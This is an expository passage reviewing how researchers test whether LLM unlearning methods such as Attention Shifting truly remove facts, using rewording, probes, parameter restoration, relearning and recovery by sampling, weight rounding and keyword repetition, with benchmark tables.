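The easiest test is to reword the question. When Tan and colleagues did this with Attention Shifting, ROUGE-L on the forgotten answers rose only from 0.02 to 0.11. They also checked the model's 50 most likely tokens, and the forgotten words were missing 93% of the time on the original questions and 92% on the reworded ones. They conclude that the method suppresses the underlying memory pathways and doesn't just mask them. The suppression clearly isn't tied to one wording. But these tests measure only the model's output, and thoroughly blocking access to a fact would give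 the same results as erasing it.

Multi-step questions test for a forgotten fact indirectly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France, and asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. A model trained to forget his nationality may still answer "Europe", which suggests that it used the link to France. The answer could also come from a guess based on his name, or from a separate stored link between Louis Joseph and Europe. There are so few continents that a model could also be right by chance, so the result means little without a comparison with a model that never learned the fact.

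### Probing internal states

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used to find facts that a model never stated. Suppose training has made a model give the wrong sport for a basketball player. A probe for basketball computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector at some layer, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that researchers fit on other players, whose sports the model still gives correctly. If the probe also detects basketball for the edited player, $h$ contains information about the true sport. The prompt contains only the player's name, so this information has to come from the weights. Fitting the probe on other players matters because a probe fitted on the forgotten ones could simply memorise their sports.

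A probe that finds a fact doesn't show that the model uses it, and a probe that finds nothing is even less informative. For example, Attention Shifting could stop early heads from combining the tokens of the name "Jaime Vasquez". A probe would then find no trace of his birth date, even though the MLP weights hadn't changed.

### Putting original parts back

Researchers who have kept the original model can restore its parts one at a time. If restoring one part brings the answer back, the change to that part was needed for the forgetting. Query and key matrices determine only where heads attend, so if restoring them is enough, the rest of the model must still have held the answer. Restoring an original MLP layer is less conclusive, because the layer might contain the fact. Nguyen and colleagues' hybrid of old MLP weights and new attention weights had the same problem.

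In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) restored parameters in this way and also moved internal vectors between models. They traced the apparent forgetting mainly to the coefficients (match strengths) in the last layer's MLP. The last layer is very late for a fact to disappear, since causal tracing usually finds the decisive MLP layers near the middle of a model.

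In an invented example, the earlier layers give "Abilov" a score of 9 and the next-best name a score of 5. Unlearning makes the last MLP layer subtract 6 from "Abilov", so the other name scores higher. Restoring the original coefficients puts "Abilov" back on top, because the earlier layers were still producing it. Hong and colleagues also found that this kind of unlearning changes a model's behaviour on unrelated material, which would make sense if it works through a layer that helps to produce every answer.

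We know the result of a restoration test for Attention Shifting in advance, because removing the adapters gives back the original model. The test would be more informative for Attention Smoothing, which can change attention and MLP weights together. Restoring only the query and key matrices would show how much of the forgetting depends on where the heads attend. Zare Zade and colleagues don't report restoration, probing or relearning tests.

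### Relearning

A relearning test compares how quickly a model relearns forgotten facts with how quickly it learns new ones. Suppose a model needs 40 training steps to learn 100 new facts about invented authors, but only 10 to relearn 100 forgotten ones. The difference suggests that the model retained some trace of the forgotten facts. The two sets have to be equally difficult, and the same model should learn both, because Nguyen and colleagues found that memorising one set of sequences makes a model faster at memorising the next. Even then, the model may relearn quickly because it still knows related facts, such as the author's name and genre.

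A simpler objection is that retraining on the forgotten facts teaches them again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this by retraining on half of the forgotten facts and testing the other half. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) adopted this method in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and pointed out that it works only if the facts are independent. If all the forgotten athletes play basketball, a model retrained on half of them can reasonably answer "basketball" for the rest.

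The split-half test is best at detecting a block that many facts share. If a model has learned to ignore the names of certain authors, retraining it on some of those authors may also stop it from ignoring the others. If training has blocked each fact separately, the facts left out of retraining may stay hidden even though the model still stores them. Retraining may not be needed, since Guo and colleagues cite work by Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) in which examples in the prompt were enough to bring back forbidden knowledge.

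### Editing fact lookup or fact extraction

Guo and colleagues used these tests to compare edits to two parts of the model. In the three-step account of recall, MLP layers look up facts about the subject, and later components, including attention heads, extract the one needed to answer the question. Editing the extraction components might leave the fact in place and only stop it from reaching the output, while editing the lookup layers should change the facts available to extract.

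The researchers used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a list of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In the main task, they trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. To find the lookup layers, they fitted probes at every layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For comparison, they used causal tracing to choose components by their effect on the output. In each case, they trained only the chosen components and kept the number of trained parameters about the same.

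Only the models edited at the lookup layers carried the new sport over to multiple-choice questions to any real extent. They chose it more than 40% more often than models edited elsewhere. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes in the early layers could still identify the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, the probes found much less of the original sport and soon detected the new one instead.

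In the split-half relearning test, models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. If these figures are accuracies, 20% is below the one in three expected from guessing among the three sports, so it is no evidence that the models with lookup edits recovered the correct sports.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to argue that middle MLP layers store facts, led to the wrong components. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that methods that rank components by their effect on the output favour the ones that extract and format the answer. When they let such methods choose individual weights to switch off, a larger proportion of the extraction parameters changed than of the lookup parameters. Restricting causal tracing to MLP layers didn't help, and relearning largely undid those edits too.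 Some MLP layers also belong to the extraction step, so the difference between extraction and lookup isn't simply one between attention and MLP layers.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, edits guided by effects on the output often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found about tracing and editing. But choosing layers by what they contribute to the intermediate vectors did help, which qualifies that finding.

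The relearning evidence comes from only one task, though. When the team changed every player of one sport to golf, the facts were no longer independent, and the model relearned them too easily for the test to distinguish between the edits. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost none of the facts, whichever components the team had edited. The edits may all have removed the facts, or the facts may have been too varied for retraining on some to help with the others. Lookup edits still did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions.

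The main task also replaced facts with false ones, which isn't the same as removing them. A lookup layer might add a strong baseball signal to a weaker basketball one, much as a ROME edit may override an old fact that stays in the weights. A probe would then detect baseball even if the old association remained. Still, these edits changed the information that later heads receive, whereas editing only the heads would leave the original information available to any other head that can read it.

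### Attention Shifting on a 2026 benchmark

Some recovery methods need no retraining. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each prompt token influences the output before and after unlearning. They conclude that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave knowledge that emphasizing keywords can recover or to ruin the model's general performance. Their recovery method, FocusOnKey, repeats key words already in the question, so it adds no information about the answer. This repetition is a little like attention steering, but done through the prompt.

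Qian and colleagues include FocusOnKey and two other recovery methods in their benchmark. One samples five answers and counts a success if at least one is right. The other rounds the model's weights to 4 bits, which developers often do to save memory. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight that was 0.32 before unlearning and 0.34 after becomes 0.3 in both cases, so rounding removes the effect of unlearning on that weight. Rounding can't put a fact into a model, so a fact that reliably returns must still have been in the model after unlearning.

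The benchmark tests six unlearning methods, including Attention Shifting but not Attention Smoothing. Two of the others are gradient ascent and NPO, a more stable variant of it. Task vectors subtract the weight changes that come from extra training on the forgotten material. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for that material in a random direction, and PALU evens out the scores of the leading next tokens at the start of sensitive passages. The questions draw on Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. The forgetting score is

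$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

Qian and colleagues call this "forget quality", but it is unrelated to TOFU's p-value of the same name. A score of 100% means the model gets every question wrong, and a negative score means it does better than before. The table gives the percentages for Attention Shifting.

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
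|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.8 | 56.5 | 16.1 |
| Chain of two facts | −16.3 | 39.8 | 10.5 |
| Subject under another name | 61.5 | 36.7 | 29.1 |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 71.0 | 78.5 | 35.6 |
| Property that two subjects share | 72.5 | 47.3 | 18.8 |
| General rule applied to a case | −54.8 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Rule applied in reverse | −43.9 | 65.1 | 14.4 |

In two of the three models, Attention Shifting hardly worked even on direct questions. A score of 5.8% means that a model that began with 80% accuracy would still have 75%. Tan and colleagues had much better results on TOFU, but the model had learned TOFU's invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be harder to suppress.

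Qwen3-14B forgot more than half of what it was asked directly, but less when the question involved a chain of facts or a general rule. We'd expect this if the model could still reach the facts in other ways. However, some of the multi-step questions can be answered without the forgotten fact. In one example, the premises are that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it. It follows by logic alone that the person isn't a student of Dumbledore. Questions like this may explain some of the negative scores, since a model can get better at them without recalling anything.

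The next table shows how much the recovery methods brought back in Qwen3-14B, counting only direct questions whose answers the model seemed to have forgotten.

| Unlearning method | Forgetting score | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by rounding | Recovered by repeating key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.3% | 18.0% | 79.7% | 8.6% |
| NPO | 28.4% | 29.8% | 82.1% | 25.3% |
| Task vectors | 60.9% | 15.9% | 66.4% | 16.9% |
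| PALU | 80.4% | 51.8% | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| RMU | 17.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| Attention Shifting | 56.5% | 96.0% | 79.0% | 90.9% |

Attention Shifting and task vectors suppressed a similar share of the answers, but repeating key words recovered 90.9% of them after Attention Shifting and only 16.9% after task vectors. This fits Attention Shifting's method, which turns attention away from such words. Sampling five answers recovered even more, 96%. Five attempts make lucky guesses more likely, since a guess that is right 10% of the time succeeds at least once in five independent tries 41% of the time. The benchmark also has no comparison with a model that never learned the facts, but guessing is unlikely to account for a recovery rate of 96%.

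In Llama, the three methods recovered between 56% and 79% of the answers that Attention Shifting had suppressed. These figures are weaker evidence because there were few such answers, and the model had probably barely got many of them right beforehand.

Results from Qwen3-32B show that a failed recovery can be misleading. Sampling recovered 90.8% of the answers that Attention Shifting had suppressed, while rounding the weights and repeating key words recovered none. Someone who had tried only the last two might have concluded that the facts were gone. If Qian and colleagues used the original design, which leaves all the model's own weights frozen, the facts were still there. Attention Shifting with frozen weights is therefore useful for checking the tests themselves, because any test that finds nothing in such a model has missed facts that are still there.

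The benchmark provides an outside test of Attention Shifting on multi-step questions and recovery. It doesn't include relearning or probing tests, and Tan and colleagues don't report any.

### When blocking access may be enough

For many purposes it may not matter whether the fact is still in the weights. Tan and colleagues accept that traces may remain but still describe their method as a practical solution for common unlearning needs. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) defines removal entirely by behaviour, requiring the model to become much worse at reproducing the targeted text. A model that stores every fact but can't retrieve any of them would meet this definition.

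There is a reasonable case for this view. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their date of birth mainly cares about what it tells people. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it or restore its old weights. Trying to remove more can also weaken the model's reasoning. On the Wikidata questions, PALU halved Llama's score on a set of reasoning tests, while RMU kept 99.2% of that score but did little to remove the facts.

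The case depends on the suppression lasting, however. An ordinary user can sample several answers or repeat key words, even by accident, and a developer may round the weights without thinking about unlearning. Later training can also undo the effect. Tan and colleagues warn that when a model receives successive requests to forget, retained text that is too similar to the forgotten material may partly reverse earlier forgetting. Zare Zade and colleagues tested Attention Smoothing on up to ten rounds of requests on TOFU, and it performed better than the other methods. But they scored forgetting only on the current round's authors, so the results don't show whether facts about authors from earlier rounds had come back.

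A developer who hosts the model can at least repeat the questions after every update, rewording them and sampling several answers to each. But if the weights are published, anyone who already has some of the forgotten facts could retrain the model on them to recover others, as Guo and colleagues did with half of their athletes.
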